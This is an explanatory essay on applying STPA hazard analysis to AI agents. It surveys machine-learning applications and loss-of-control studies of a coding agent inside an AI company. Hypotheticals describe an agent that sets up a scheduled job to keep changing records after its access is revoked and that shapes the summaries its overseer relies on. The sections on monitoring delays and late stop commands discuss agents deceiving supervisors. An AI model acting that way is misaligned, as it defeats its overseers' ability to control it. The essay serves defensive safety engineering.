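# Does STPA apply to AI agents that can change their own control loops?

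## How STPA works and what it takes as given

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how a system could cause harm, preferably before anyone builds it. Engineers have used it on aircraft, cars and missile defences. An analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, each of which sends commands to something below it and gets information back. Every later step depends on this drawing, including the next, in which the analyst works out when each command would be dangerous.

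That dependence is awkward for AI agents, which are systems in which an AI model plans and acts through software tools over many steps, with limited human direction. While it runs, an agent may gain new ways to act, find new sources of information, or begin to influence the decisions of the people and programs that supervise it. The drawing then no longer matches the system. How much this matters depends on what STPA assumes, which is less than its diagrams suggest at first.

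### From failed parts to inadequate control

Older methods of hazard analysis look for parts that fail. A fault tree works backwards from an accident through the combinations of failures that would produce it, while a failure modes and effects analysis works forwards from each component. Engineers then usually estimate a probability for each failure and combine the estimates. According to the STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), this works only if the components operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole, no feedback loops connect them, and an engineer can study their interactions two at a time. Electromechanical systems met these conditions closely enough, but software-heavy systems often do not, and software does not fail at random in a way that yields a probability. Even for hardware, the estimates can be badly wrong. The manufacturer of one aircraft battery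 estimated that cell venting would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is a cleaner case because no component failed. The spacecraft used descent engines to slow its fall, and its software had to shut them down when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the vibration caused the sensors to send a brief signal. The software treated this as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in the workshop tutorial *STPA Introduction*, points out that the sensors stayed within their specification and the computer did what its specification required. Checking each component for failures would therefore not have revealed the problem. The designers knew that the legs would produce false signals, but nobody had put this into the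 software requirements.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a different account of accidents, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. In STAMP, losses come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. A broken valve still counts as a cause, but so does a missing requirement, a manager's bad instruction or a regulator who hears of a problem too late. STPA is the procedure that Leveson built on STAMP. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) applies an early version of it to an aircraft collision avoidance system and to Ontario's public water supply. She judged her analysis of the collision avoidance system more complete than a fault tree made by the research organisation MITRE for the US aviation regulator.

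Leveson and Thomas make the broader claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, and more. This claim calls for some caution because they developed STPA and cite presentations at MIT's STAMP workshops as evidence. For AI agents, it is enough that STPA covers accidents in which every component meets its specification, such as when an agent does what its instructions permit, with bad results.

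### The four steps, with an example

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) presents STPA in two steps. Leveson and Thomas also count the preparation, which makes four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios.

**Defining the purpose** starts with stakeholders naming the losses they will not accept, such as deaths, damaged property, a failed mission or leaked data. The analyst then identifies hazards, which Leveson and Thomas define as system states or sets of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions. This definition separates what designers can control from what they cannot. For example, the designers of a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind, so the hazard is the release of radioactive material, and wind that carries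 it to a town is one of the worst-case conditions. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition that must hold to prevent the hazard.

Consider a company that lets an AI agent maintain its customer database. An engineer (E) assigns tasks to the agent (A) and can stop it. E also sets access rules in a permission service (P), a program that grants and revokes A's access. A changes records in the database (D). A monitor (M) watches the changes in D and sends alerts to E. The company wants to avoid one loss, that customers lose a service because the records behind it are wrong. Two hazards could lead there:

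- H-1: The database holds wrong or incomplete records.
- H-2: The database is open to changes that no current task calls for.

H-2 is a hazard because it can lead to harm if an outsider plants a misleading instruction in a customer's message and A acts on it, even though it does no harm under ordinary conditions. The matching safety constraint is that the database must be open only to changes that a current task calls for.

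**Modelling the control structure** means drawing the feedback loops. A controller is a person, organisation or program that issues control actions to a process. It acts on the process through actuators and receives feedback through sensors. Every controller has a control algorithm, which selects its actions, and a process model, which consists of its assumptions about the process. A simple thermostat's process model contains little more than the current and target temperatures, while an air traffic controller keeps a far larger one in mind. Controllers with more authority are drawn higher in the diagram, so commands run down and feedback runs up.

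In the example, the order from top to bottom is E, P, A, D. P is above A because it decides what A may access. M gives no commands, so it is part of the feedback path from D to E. A gets its own feedback by reading the records. There are six control actions: E assigns a task, stops A, and sets access rules; P grants access and revokes it; and A changes records.

Beginners often misread these drawings, so Leveson and Thomas devote a section to the common mistakes. A control structure is a functional model, so its arrows show what information can pass between the parts, not the wires or servers that carry it. It also isn't an executable model that someone could run as a simulation. Their last warning, that a control structure "does not assume obedience", matters most for AI. A downward arrow means only that the design includes some way of sending the command. In their aviation example, the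 arrow from air traffic control to the flight crew doesn't mean that the controllers will send the right instruction, that the radio will work or that the pilots will comply. The later steps of STPA are meant to find out how each of these could go wrong. The possibility that AI agents may ignore their instructions is therefore not a valid objection to STPA, because the method doesn't assume that pilots or software will obey.

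**Identifying unsafe control actions** is the most mechanical part. An unsafe control action (UCA) is one that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which this can happen:

1. The controller does not give the action.
2. The controller gives it.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The action stops too soon or lasts too long.

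The analyst applies each of these guide phrases to each control action. Six actions and four phrases give 24 combinations, and the table lists one hazardous context for each combination that can be hazardous.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late, out of order | Stopped too soon, applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E assigns a task to A | Known errors await repair | The task names the wrong records | An earlier task on the same records is still running | Not applicable |
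| E stops A | A is changing records outside its task | A has changed only part of a linked set | A has already overwritten the last good copy | Not applicable |
| E sets access rules in P | New records are open by default | The rule opens records that no task needs | A has already begun work on the records | Not applicable |
| P grants A access | A has repaired half of a linked set and needs the rest | No task is open | E has not yet set the rule | Not applicable |
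| P revokes A's access | A's task has ended | A is partway through a linked set | A's task ended hours ago | Not applicable |
| A changes records in D | Live services are using records known to be wrong | The records lie outside the task | The backup has not finished | The batch ends before the last linked record |

Five of the 24 questions do not apply, because a command such as "stop" has no duration. Omitting them loses nothing, since access that lasts too long is treated as a late revocation. Similarly, Leveson and Thomas can describe an aircraft's braking either as one continuous command or as separate commands to start and stop.

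Two of the cells are worth working through. A complete UCA names the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the hazard:

- UCA-1: P does not revoke A's access when A's task has ended [H-2].
- UCA-2: E stops A when A has changed some of a set of linked records and not the rest [H-1].

The context in a UCA has to be the true state of the system. "E stops A when E wrongly thinks A has gone astray" would be written incorrectly, because it mixes the unsafe action with its cause, which STPA addresses later. Inverting each UCA gives a constraint on a controller. For example, P must revoke A's access when A's task has ended, and E must not stop A in the middle of a linked set.

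The constraint on E can conflict with another cell in the table, where the hazard comes from E not stopping A while A is changing records outside its task. A could be doing that in the middle of a linked set of changes, and then E has no safe choice. The solution is to change the design so that D applies linked changes all together or not at all, which lets E stop A at any moment. Conflicts of this kind are much of what an analyst hopes to find, and they can appear even when no part of the system has broken.

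**Identifying loss scenarios** means finding what could cause the hazards. Leveson and Thomas distinguish scenarios that explain why a controller would take an unsafe action from those in which the controller acts properly but the action is carried out badly or not at all.

UCA-1 can occur because E gives the task to A directly, and no arrow in the drawing shows a signal to P when the task ends. P's process model therefore still shows the task as open, and P leaves the access in place. Leveson and Thomas classify this as feedback that the controller needs but the design lacks. The remedy is a signal to P when a task closes, or a time limit on every grant.

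UCA-2 has a different cause. Suppose M sends one alert for each changed record and A repairs 400 linked records in a minute. E sees many alerts, mistakes A for a runaway program and stops it halfway through the repair. The alerts were accurate, but E misread them because they do not show which task a change belongs to. The designers should add the task to each alert.

The other kind of scenario concerns the path from the command to its effect. For example, E stops A in time and A halts, but D still applies changes that A had already queued. The records are then wrong even though no controller did anything unsafe. To prevent this, the designers would need a stop command that also empties the queue.

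Leveson and Thomas state that the four types of unsafe control action, which form the columns of the STPA table, are provably complete. The rows list the control actions shown in the control structure diagram, and the method offers no proof that the diagram contains every action a controller can take.

### What a controller needs in order to control

Behind the four steps stands an older piece of control theory. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson lists four conditions for controlling a process, which Thomas credits to the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby:

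- **Goal condition:** the controller must have a goal or goals. In STAMP these are the safety constraints that it has to enforce.
- **Action condition:** the controller must be able to affect the state of the system.
- **Model condition:** the controller must be, or contain, a model of the system.
- **Observability condition:** the controller must be able to ascertain the state of the system.

Thomas traces accidents to violations of these conditions, and each scenario above violates one. P had a goal and could revoke access, but it could not observe when the task ended. E could observe the changes and stop A, but had a wrong model of what A was doing.

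The conditions also help show how a change affects the whole system. E controls A only as long as E's commands reach everything A does, E's feedback shows what A is doing, and E's model of what A can do is roughly right. Giving A new abilities may therefore end E's control of A, even if E itself doesn't change.

### Three ways in which the structure can change

A structure change adds, removes or redirects a control action, a feedback path or a controller after someone has drawn the control structure. Three kinds are relevant to AI agents.

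**A new actuator** gives a controller a way to act that the drawing does not show. In the example, A creates a scheduled job (a small program that runs at set times) that also changes records in D.

**A new sensor** gives a controller information that the drawing does not show it receiving. For example, A begins to read M's alerts, which the drawing shows going only to E.

**Influence over a controller** means that a part of the system begins to shape the decisions of one of its controllers. For example, E sets the access rules based on summaries of A's work, and A starts writing those summaries itself.

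None of these requires A to disobey an instruction, break into anything or have bad intentions. People buy agents for tasks like writing a summary for a busy engineer.

The influence case is the hardest to describe in STPA's terms, because Leveson and Thomas insist that influence is not control. For them, control involves decisions made in pursuit of a goal, and usually authority and supervision as well. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond, but does not control it. By the same reasoning, A's summaries would go into the drawing as feedback running up from A to E, however much they sway E's decisions. Leveson and Thomas add that a mislabelled arrow seldom does much damage, which is fair as long as the arrow is in the drawing. An analyst who has drawn a command as feedback will miss it when looking for unsafe control actions, but will come across it again when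 asking how feedback could be late, missing or wrong.

Control structures were also changing long before AI. In 1994, two US Air Force fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters had newer, jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the older sets in the helicopters. An upgrade to one part of the system had removed a communication path between two others. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson calls this "asynchronous evolution", Leplat's term for a change in one part of a system without the changes it requires elsewhere.

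### What the analysis holds fixed

In a single pass through the four steps, the analyst works from a fixed set of losses, hazards, controllers, processes, control actions and feedback paths, with a fixed system boundary and hierarchy of authority. The analyst generates the UCAs by asking four questions about each control action in the drawing, and so never asks them about an action that is missing from it. Before A creates its scheduled job, the table has no row for creating jobs or for what the job does.

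STPA allows most other things to vary. Commands may not reach their target, sensors may give wrong readings, controllers may ignore correct feedback, and safeguards may fail when needed. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record a UCA even if a backup should catch it. The causes they list include control algorithms that become inadequate as things change, actuators that degrade, conflicting commands from other controllers, and a process that responds as if it had received a command when nobody sent one. An analyst considering that last cause might ask how records in D could change while A is idle, and so think of something like the scheduled job. But the list describes the cause only in general terms, so the analyst has to imagine the job unaided.

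Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as iterative, and any part of an analysis can change between passes. Engineers can begin with one controller, one control action and one process, and fill in the rest as they learn more. If an important unsafe control action leads to none of the listed hazards, the list is probably incomplete and the analyst should extend it. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the engineers who used STPA on the US missile defence system handled proposed changes by updating the control structure diagrams and then the results.

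STPA is based on STAMP, which treats systems as continually adapting. Leveson proposed STAMP in 2004, complaining that older methods dealt in "static engineering designs". In *Engineering a Safer World* she writes that control structures "always change over time", particularly those that include people and organisations. But someone must still notice a change and redraw the diagram, and Leveson assigns that work to people. When a change is planned, a management-of-change procedure requires engineers to revisit the analysis. To catch unplanned changes, analysts record the assumptions behind their work, and auditors check during operation whether these still hold. The handbook develops this idea into leading indicators of risk.

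The assumption that only human controllers change their own control algorithms looks dated. Following Thomas, *Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes automated controllers, which have "basically static control algorithms" apart from periodic updates, from human controllers, who change theirs as they work. People experiment to learn how a system behaves and adjust their methods as their goals change. By that description an AI agent is like a human controller, although an engineer drawing the control diagram would naturally label it as software. STPA can accommodate this, because analysts ask the same four questions about human controllers and expect the causes to be harder to find.

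Human operators also change the structure itself. Leveson describes a cabinet with a high-power source inside and a warning light that shows whether the power is off. She writes that operators may find a way around the light if it slows them down, and then a feedback path that the analysis relied on is no longer used. She leaves this workaround to performance audits rather than entering it in the table of unsafe control actions. That is reasonable for a workshop where habits change over months, but an agent can create a scheduled job in seconds.

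Audits and reviews can also lapse. When engineers designed the Space Shuttle, they identified the danger of foam striking its thermal surfaces. *Engineering a Safer World* recounts that, in the years before the loss of *Columbia*, NASA dropped the process for updating the hazard analysis in response to in-flight anomalies. The standard in force required the analysis to be revisited only when a design was new or had changed.

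## What STPA has been applied to in machine learning

Machine learning developers pick a type of model, often a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts its parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. In STPA's terms, the trained model is a controller whose control algorithm nobody wrote and few people can read. In most published applications, analysts try to deal with this difficulty by looking for what made a control algorithm bad or by testing how it behaves. They keep the control structure around it as they first drew it.

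### Adding the training process to the diagram

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, before language-model agents came into wide use. They started from 144 papers and kept 31, published between 2015 and 2023, that combined STPA with machine learning in their methods or case studies. Autonomous road vehicles were the most common subject. Other papers dealt with ships, drones and mobile robots, and one with privacy in a smart television. Seventeen of the 31 changed STPA or combined it with another technique, such as fault trees.

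Qi and colleagues found two gaps. First, the control structure in 29 of the papers covered only the system in operation. That is normally enough for conventional equipment, but a trained model may misread a scene because of its data, design or training, and watching the car alone will not reveal the cause. Second, all the papers treated the learned component as a single box, so they lacked detail about it.

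DeepSTPA extends STPA by adding control loops for preparing the data, training the model and evaluating it, with the developers as controllers. It also divides the learned component into the layers of its neural network. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, had already tried a similar division on an underwater vehicle, using HAZOP, an older method in which experts look for deviations from the intended design.

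DeepSTPA's worked example is an automatic emergency brake, which stops a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted in time. A neural network decides when to brake and learns to do so by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. The program gradually learns a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation to collect as much reward as possible.

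For comparison, Qi and colleagues took another team's plain STPA of an emergency brake, which showed only sensors, a controller and actuators. An analyst with that drawing will readily see that the component might not send the correct braking signal. With the larger drawing, Qi and colleagues add four more unsafe control actions:

- A developer writes an incomplete reward function, for example by leaving out a secondary goal.
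- A developer sets the training parameters wrongly.
- A layer that extracts features from the input uses too large a window or step, and so passes on too little information.
- The network's estimate of the best achievable reward differs from the true value.

The findings about developers are useful because a developer is a controller in the ordinary sense, and a company can act on the findings by reviewing reward functions before training starts. The findings about the network's interior fit the method less well. A window that is too large explains why the braking signal might be wrong, so it belongs among the loss scenarios rather than the commands.

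Qi and colleagues rated plain STPA and DeepSTPA on six attributes. They judged that plain STPA identifies hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", but they rated the time and difficulty of using DeepSTPA as high and those of plain STPA as low. This is weak evidence, because they were rating their own method and report no hazard counts or trials with independent analysts. They also concede that the result is unsurprising, since a diagram with more control actions yields more unsafe ones.

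DeepSTPA's treatment of retraining is more relevant to a system that changes. Data from the road go back to the developers, who may then train and install a new model. DeepSTPA treats this as an ordinary control loop, so the analyst can ask what happens if the developers retrain too late or on incomplete data. People decide when to change the controller, and the diagram shows the path by which they do it.

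### Authority that depends on how people use a system

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) used STPA unaltered to see whether a method from aviation and nuclear power could find social and ethical risks in tools that generate pictures from text. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such tools. They then ran three STPA analyses, which covered how a company prepares training data, how it combines the model with filters in a public demo, and how a filmmaker uses the demo to sketch a video for a client. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

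*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) reports 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions in its analyses. Many of them concern deadlines within an organization. In the analysis of training data, one team sets the requirements for filtering and another builds the filters. An unsafe control action occurs when the requirements arrive too late. In one loss scenario, this happens because the first team has too many reviews to do, so the second goes ahead with old filters and harmful images enter the training set. An analyst can find this problem without knowing the model's internals, which is an advantage when the model is a black box.

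In the text-to-image analyses, the researchers also found that filters built on English words could affect how the language changes, a hazard they believed to be new. But only the team and its sources judged the results. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues call the work illustrative and describe it as a "point-in-time snapshot" of one possible configuration.

*From Silos to Systems* adds two medical cases and draws on all three to produce a guide, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). An analyst using PHASE treats models, datasets, filters, people and whole teams as possible controllers or controlled processes. The list of losses can include privacy or creativity as well as injury, and the system boundary includes development as well as use. The third step of STPA needed very little change because its four questions about each control action work much as before.

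The larger change is to the control structure, and one of the medical cases shows why. A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a linear regression model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. The model currently runs in the background for research, and clinicians do not act on it. If the hospital put it into use and let physicians ignore its alarms, the physicians would be at the top of the diagram and the alarms would be feedback to them. If the hospital instead required physicians to follow the alarms, the alert system would move above them and the alarm would become a control action, even though the software would be the same. Rismani and colleagues drew both diagrams, with two control actions in one and three in the other.

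That is a structure change, and STPA handled it without trouble. But the analysts could foresee both arrangements, and the structure changes only when the hospital decides to switch.

The other medical case has a learner that may keep adapting while it works. Researchers in Canada are developing a reinforcement learning program for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetic patient's glucose and pumps insulin automatically. The program sets how much insulin the pump delivers and when. The analysis of the device with no person in the loop found 17 unsafe control actions, all involving too much or too little insulin. The causes included a badly designed reward function, a broken glucose monitor and a monitor that takes readings at the wrong rate.

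Rismani and colleagues claim that PHASE covers a class of loss scenario that traditional STPA does not typically consider, in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards. This is less new than they suggest, because the STPA handbook already lists outdated control algorithms as a cause. The third step of the PHASE guide goes further, warning that some generative systems develop new capabilities, which "could present themselves as emerging control actions". Such an action would have no row in the analyst's table. The guide advises analysts to think carefully about the type and context of each action and to update the analysis when the control structure changes, but it gives no procedure for noticing that a new action has appeared.

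The evidence that PHASE helps its users is thin. The lead author checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Rismani and colleagues also tried the guide with students in a graduate course and at workshops, and revised it in response to feedback, but they report no figures from these trials. They didn't compare PHASE with plain STPA by having separate analysts use each, so we don't know how many of the hazards depended on the adaptations.

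### Experiments in place of a control diagram

An analyst can write down that the insulin program might set too large a dose, but the neural network offers little help in explaining when it would. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, respond by testing the trained policy until it fails. Their version begins like any STPA, with losses, hazards and constraints, and then departs from it:

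- **The control structure** gives way to a division of the mission into phases, which the analyst can test one at a time. The team still trains the policy on the whole mission at once.
- **Unsafe control actions** become unsafe behaviour within a phase: too strong or too weak, mistimed, missing, or wrong for the situation.
- **Loss scenarios** come from simulated runs with disturbances such as sensor noise, slow actuators and wind.
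- **Safety requirements** take the form of operating limits and changes to the training. After retraining, the analyst repeats the tests.

Their test system is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and fly no faster than 15 metres per second. They trained the policy for 20 million time steps. They divided the mission into flying to the area, avoiding obstacles and landing, but report results only for avoiding obstacles.

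The drone succeeded every time with a single tree in its way, both in still air and in a breeze of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees, the success rate was 90% even without wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues used the recorded flight paths to trace most of the problems to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong.

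The paper concludes that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those it met in training. But in still air, with one tree and a perfect success rate, the drone passed closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum. Violating that minimum is the first hazard on the paper's own list, so the hazard occurred in runs that counted as successes. The sample is also small. If a drone succeeds in 20 runs out of 20, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still almost 14%.

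The contradiction is a good argument for doing the STPA steps, because the success rate alone would not have shown the near misses. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages with increasing wind, each of 3 million time steps, and a penalty for flying too close, but they leave the results to future work, so it is unknown whether the method makes the drone safer. They also acknowledge that their tests can miss rare failures and that a simulator may differ from a real forest.

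RL-STPA looks for loss scenarios by experiment "rather than analyzing the control structure". The one control action in its published table, "obstacle avoidance", describes what the drone does, not a command to any part of it. Skipping the control structure is sensible for a drone that can only fly. But if an operator later gave the drone a radio link through which it could instruct other drones, the analyst would have no control structure diagram to check the new link against.

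### Language models that answer questions

Most of the work on language models from 2025 and 2026 is less detailed. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) write in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that practitioners who build products with machine learning seldom look for hazards in advance. One reason, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) suggest in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, is that starting a hazard analysis from scratch is slow and difficult even for experts.

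Charnetzki and Pomales work at MITRE and carried out the analysis for the US Department of Defense. Their subject is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant ones to a language model along with the user's question. They combined STPA with published lists of AI risks to produce six ready-made hazard scenarios, which a project team can adapt:

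- A malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content.
- A user puts the system to an unauthorised use.
- The system produces unacceptable content in response to a harmless question.
- Poor output goes undetected.
- The user notices poor output but cannot correct it.
- The user relies on the system too much or too little.

They illustrate the scenarios with a fictional team of intelligence analysts. They rate undetected poor output worst, with high ratings for both technical risk and effect on the mission. For each scenario, they also suggest tests, from user trials to benchmarks of the model alone, but report no results.

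A ready-made list saves time if the system resembles the one the list was based on. Here, that is a system in which a person asks a question, the model answers, and a person acts on the answer, so the model takes no action itself. One of the discussion questions is about what access the system has to other systems on the network. A team answering it might discover that its model can do more than answer questions, but none of the six scenarios describes what could happen in that case.

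Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) also consider models that affect the world only through a person. They use STPA to study what can go wrong when language models support work on safety-critical systems, and recommend validating the output and training the engineers. They add that researchers still need to test whether these measures work in practice.

In a separate line of work, language models perform the analysis. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to carry out STPA on an emergency brake and an electricity system. They found it unreliable without human help, though with careful design it could outperform human experts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind. Its controllers include the language model, a layer of validation checks, a gate that controls report exports and an on-call engineer.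 The hazards include a call to the model that is not logged and a "constitution" that changes between runs. The second hazard is unusual in this literature because it involves a change to part of what governs the model.

Outside this group, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposes that the companies developing the most capable models use the method.

### Changing behaviour and changing structure

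The systems in these studies differ in how much they learn, but the learned parts have few ways to act.

| Study and system | What learns | What the learned part can act on | Could actuators, sensors or controllers change in operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, emergency brake | A braking policy, which developers may retrain | The brake | No |
| Rismani and colleagues, text-to-image tool | An image model and its filters | The images that a user sees | Only if developers replace a model or filter |
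| Rismani and colleagues, sepsis alert | A model of infection risk | Physicians, through alarms | Yes, if the hospital makes the alarms binding |
| Rismani and colleagues, insulin dosing | A dosing policy, which may adapt during use | The size and time of each dose | No |
| Senczyszyn and colleagues, delivery drone | A flight policy, which the team retrains between tests | The drone's own movement | No |
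| Charnetzki and Pomales, document search | A language model | Text for a person who then decides | Not by design, but a user may stop checking the text |
| *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, hazard analysis tool | A language model | The analysis that it helps to write | Its constitution can change between runs |

In most rows, retraining may change how the learned part behaves, but it will still act through the same channels. STPA can largely accommodate this because an unsafe control action is described without the controller's reasons. For example, it is hazardous for the insulin program to set a large dose when the patient's glucose is already low, whichever policy is running. That entry in the analyst's table therefore remains valid after each retraining, as does a safeguard such as a fixed dose limit in the pump. The analyst must still redo the loss scenarios and the tests, because a new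 policy may go wrong for new reasons or in situations that the old one handled well.

Changing the control loop differs from changing the model because it can defeat a safeguard that still works as designed. Suppose the company with the customer database replaces the model inside its agent. The agent may make more mistakes or fewer, but it still changes records through the access that the permission service grants, and revoking that access still stops it. Now suppose the agent has set up a scheduled job with its own access rights. The permission service revokes the agent's access on time, as the safety constraint requires, but the job keeps changing records. Better training data or more tests of the agent's record-keeping would not reveal this fault, because it lies in a path missing from the control structure diagram.

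No study in the table deals with a learned component that makes such a change itself. PHASE comes closest, with its two diagrams for the sepsis alert and its warning about emerging control actions. Charnetzki and Pomales touch on a slower version in their over-reliance scenario. An intelligence analyst who gradually stops checking the model's answers has handed over part of the decision, even if no manager made the answers binding. Rismani and colleagues admit that STPA's vocabulary of control and feedback describes this kind of social influence poorly.

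They also state that none of their cases involved an agentic system, though they expect PHASE to be useful for such systems because it shows where people do and do not have control. The problem of control loops that change has been left to researchers working on self-adaptive software and agents with tools.

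## The view that standard STPA already covers such agents

Some researchers who have analysed tool-using agents think standard STPA is sufficient. They see an agent as another component that an organisation has to supervise, and engineers have used STPA on organisations for years.

The argument for this view starts from STAMP's premise that a loss can occur without any part failing. *Why failure based thinking is not enough for AI safety* applies this premise to AI and calls such a case "a control structure failure". Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, came to a similar conclusion after a STAMP workshop at MIT. According to the center's *AI safety category error* (2026), he argues that people who talk about "AI safety" treat the technology as a system when it is only a component of one. He recommends building safe systems instead of waiting for AI itself to be safe.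 If he is right, an analyst doesn't have to settle whether a model is safe in itself, but does have to find out who can give it commands, what it can act on and how anyone would notice trouble, all of which a control structure diagram already records.

STPA also allows for members of an organisation who have their own aims. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that people may fill any position in a control loop, including sensor and actuator. They add that people and AI models are similar in that nobody can fully read the workings of either, and both may understand their situation and deceive their supervisors.

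Barrett and colleagues then compare an AI system to a company. Engineers have applied STPA to organisations in which a chief executive controls thousands of people, who together know far more and can do far more than the executive. Barrett and colleagues describe this as a weaker intelligence controlling a superintelligence. They qualify the comparison because an AI may differ from people in its speed, how hard it optimises and how far it can scale up a deception.

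A chief executive can also rely on employees to check one another, partly because they differ. But Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that a language model reviewing another model's code may share its blind spots. They also note that an agent's work varies as much as a person's does, without the social accountability that restrains people. The comparison with a chief executive therefore shows that analysts can use STPA when a controller understands less than the thing it controls, but not that the controller will succeed.

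STPA doesn't assume obedience, so a disobedient agent needs no special treatment. An agent can also be both a controller and a controlled process. In the customer database example, the engineer and the permission service control the agent, which controls the database. An analyst can therefore ask the four questions about both the commands the agent receives and the changes it makes. As with a retrained model, the reason for an unsafe action doesn't affect its entry in the table, which is the same whether the agent missed a message or had a goal of its own.

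### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues tried this out on an agent that writes code and runs commands on the internal systems of an AI developer. They based this generic developer on regulations, research and documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They assumed that it already monitors its agents, restricts what they can access and requires people to review code.

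Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition made several older methods unsuitable. A fault tree requires an identifiable triggering event, and a gradual loss of control may have none. A numerical estimate requires an agreed way to break the path to disaster into steps and some record of past cases, and they found neither.

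Their control structure has three controllers above the company's codebase:

- **A safety and security team** can stop a running copy of the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model.
- **A software engineer** can stop the agent, instruct it by chat and change its permissions.
- **The agent** writes code and runs commands on the company's computers.

They list six losses: intellectual property, the integrity of ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They concentrate on intellectual property and human control. All six are losses to the company, so the analysis covers harm to the rest of society only indirectly.

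The seven control actions produce 22 unsafe control actions, each of which leads to at least one of eight hazards. The counts below are totals of the links in the published table.

| Hazard | Unsafe control actions that lead to it, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task requires | 11 |
| The company integrates the agent's output without effective independent checks | 13 |
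| Only automated components filter the monitoring data before a person sees it | 3 |
| Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy | 18 |
| The agent receives a problem beyond what the company has validated it for | 11 |
| The agent works faster than its overseers can detect trouble and intervene | 2 |
| The agent influences the criteria, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it | 1 |
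| The deployment creates dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown | 6 |

The mismatch between safeguards and autonomy comes closest to describing an outdated control structure. Carlucci and colleagues turn it into two sensible constraints: safeguards must match the model at all times, and if they fall behind, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model to what the safeguards can handle.

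The link from the hazard to the 18 unsafe actions is much looser. One of the 18 is stopping an agent that is working normally, which would be a nuisance but would hardly make the safeguards inadequate. They would more plausibly become inadequate if the company installed a more capable model without changing its monitors. None of the three controllers in the diagram can install a model or adjust a monitor. The closest available action is the engineer changing permissions.

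A defender of standard STPA can reasonably answer that the analyst should draw a bigger diagram. If the diagram included the manager who approves new models, the analyst would soon note that the manager could approve a model before the monitoring team has recalibrated its monitors, which is an ordinary action in the wrong order. Carlucci and colleagues say they kept the diagram simple on purpose, so the omission is a limit of their example, not of the method.

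### A stop command that comes too late

The example they examine most closely is the safety team stopping the agent only after it has already produced harmful output. Their table of causes links four to this case:

- The team sees that it should act, but the company's decision procedure takes too long.
- The warning exists, but it waits in a queue or gets lost on the way.
- The warning arrives among so much routine data that the team overlooks it.
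- Automated systems have already picked up the output by the time the command arrives.

In the public descriptions that Carlucci and colleagues collected, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, though some descriptions give no figure. Some sessions last for hours or a whole day. Developers also use automatic filters that immediately block some risky actions, but only in certain kinds of work. An agent could therefore do a great deal before anyone on the safety team has a reason to stop it.

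The four causes call for different remedies. Letting the person on duty stop an agent without asking for approval could fix the slow procedure, but not a lost warning. Even a perfect stop command is useless once other systems have used the agent's output, so the company has to hold the output back before it spreads. Carlucci and colleagues include a constraint of this kind, which requires the company to slow the agent down or buffer its output until the overseers have caught up.

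Every component in this account could work correctly, and testing the model alone would reveal none of the delays. Defenders of STPA promise this kind of result. The table is less convincing because it doesn't link the late stop to the hazard that the agent works faster than its overseers can intervene, although that is plainly what happened.

### Changes that the standard method did find

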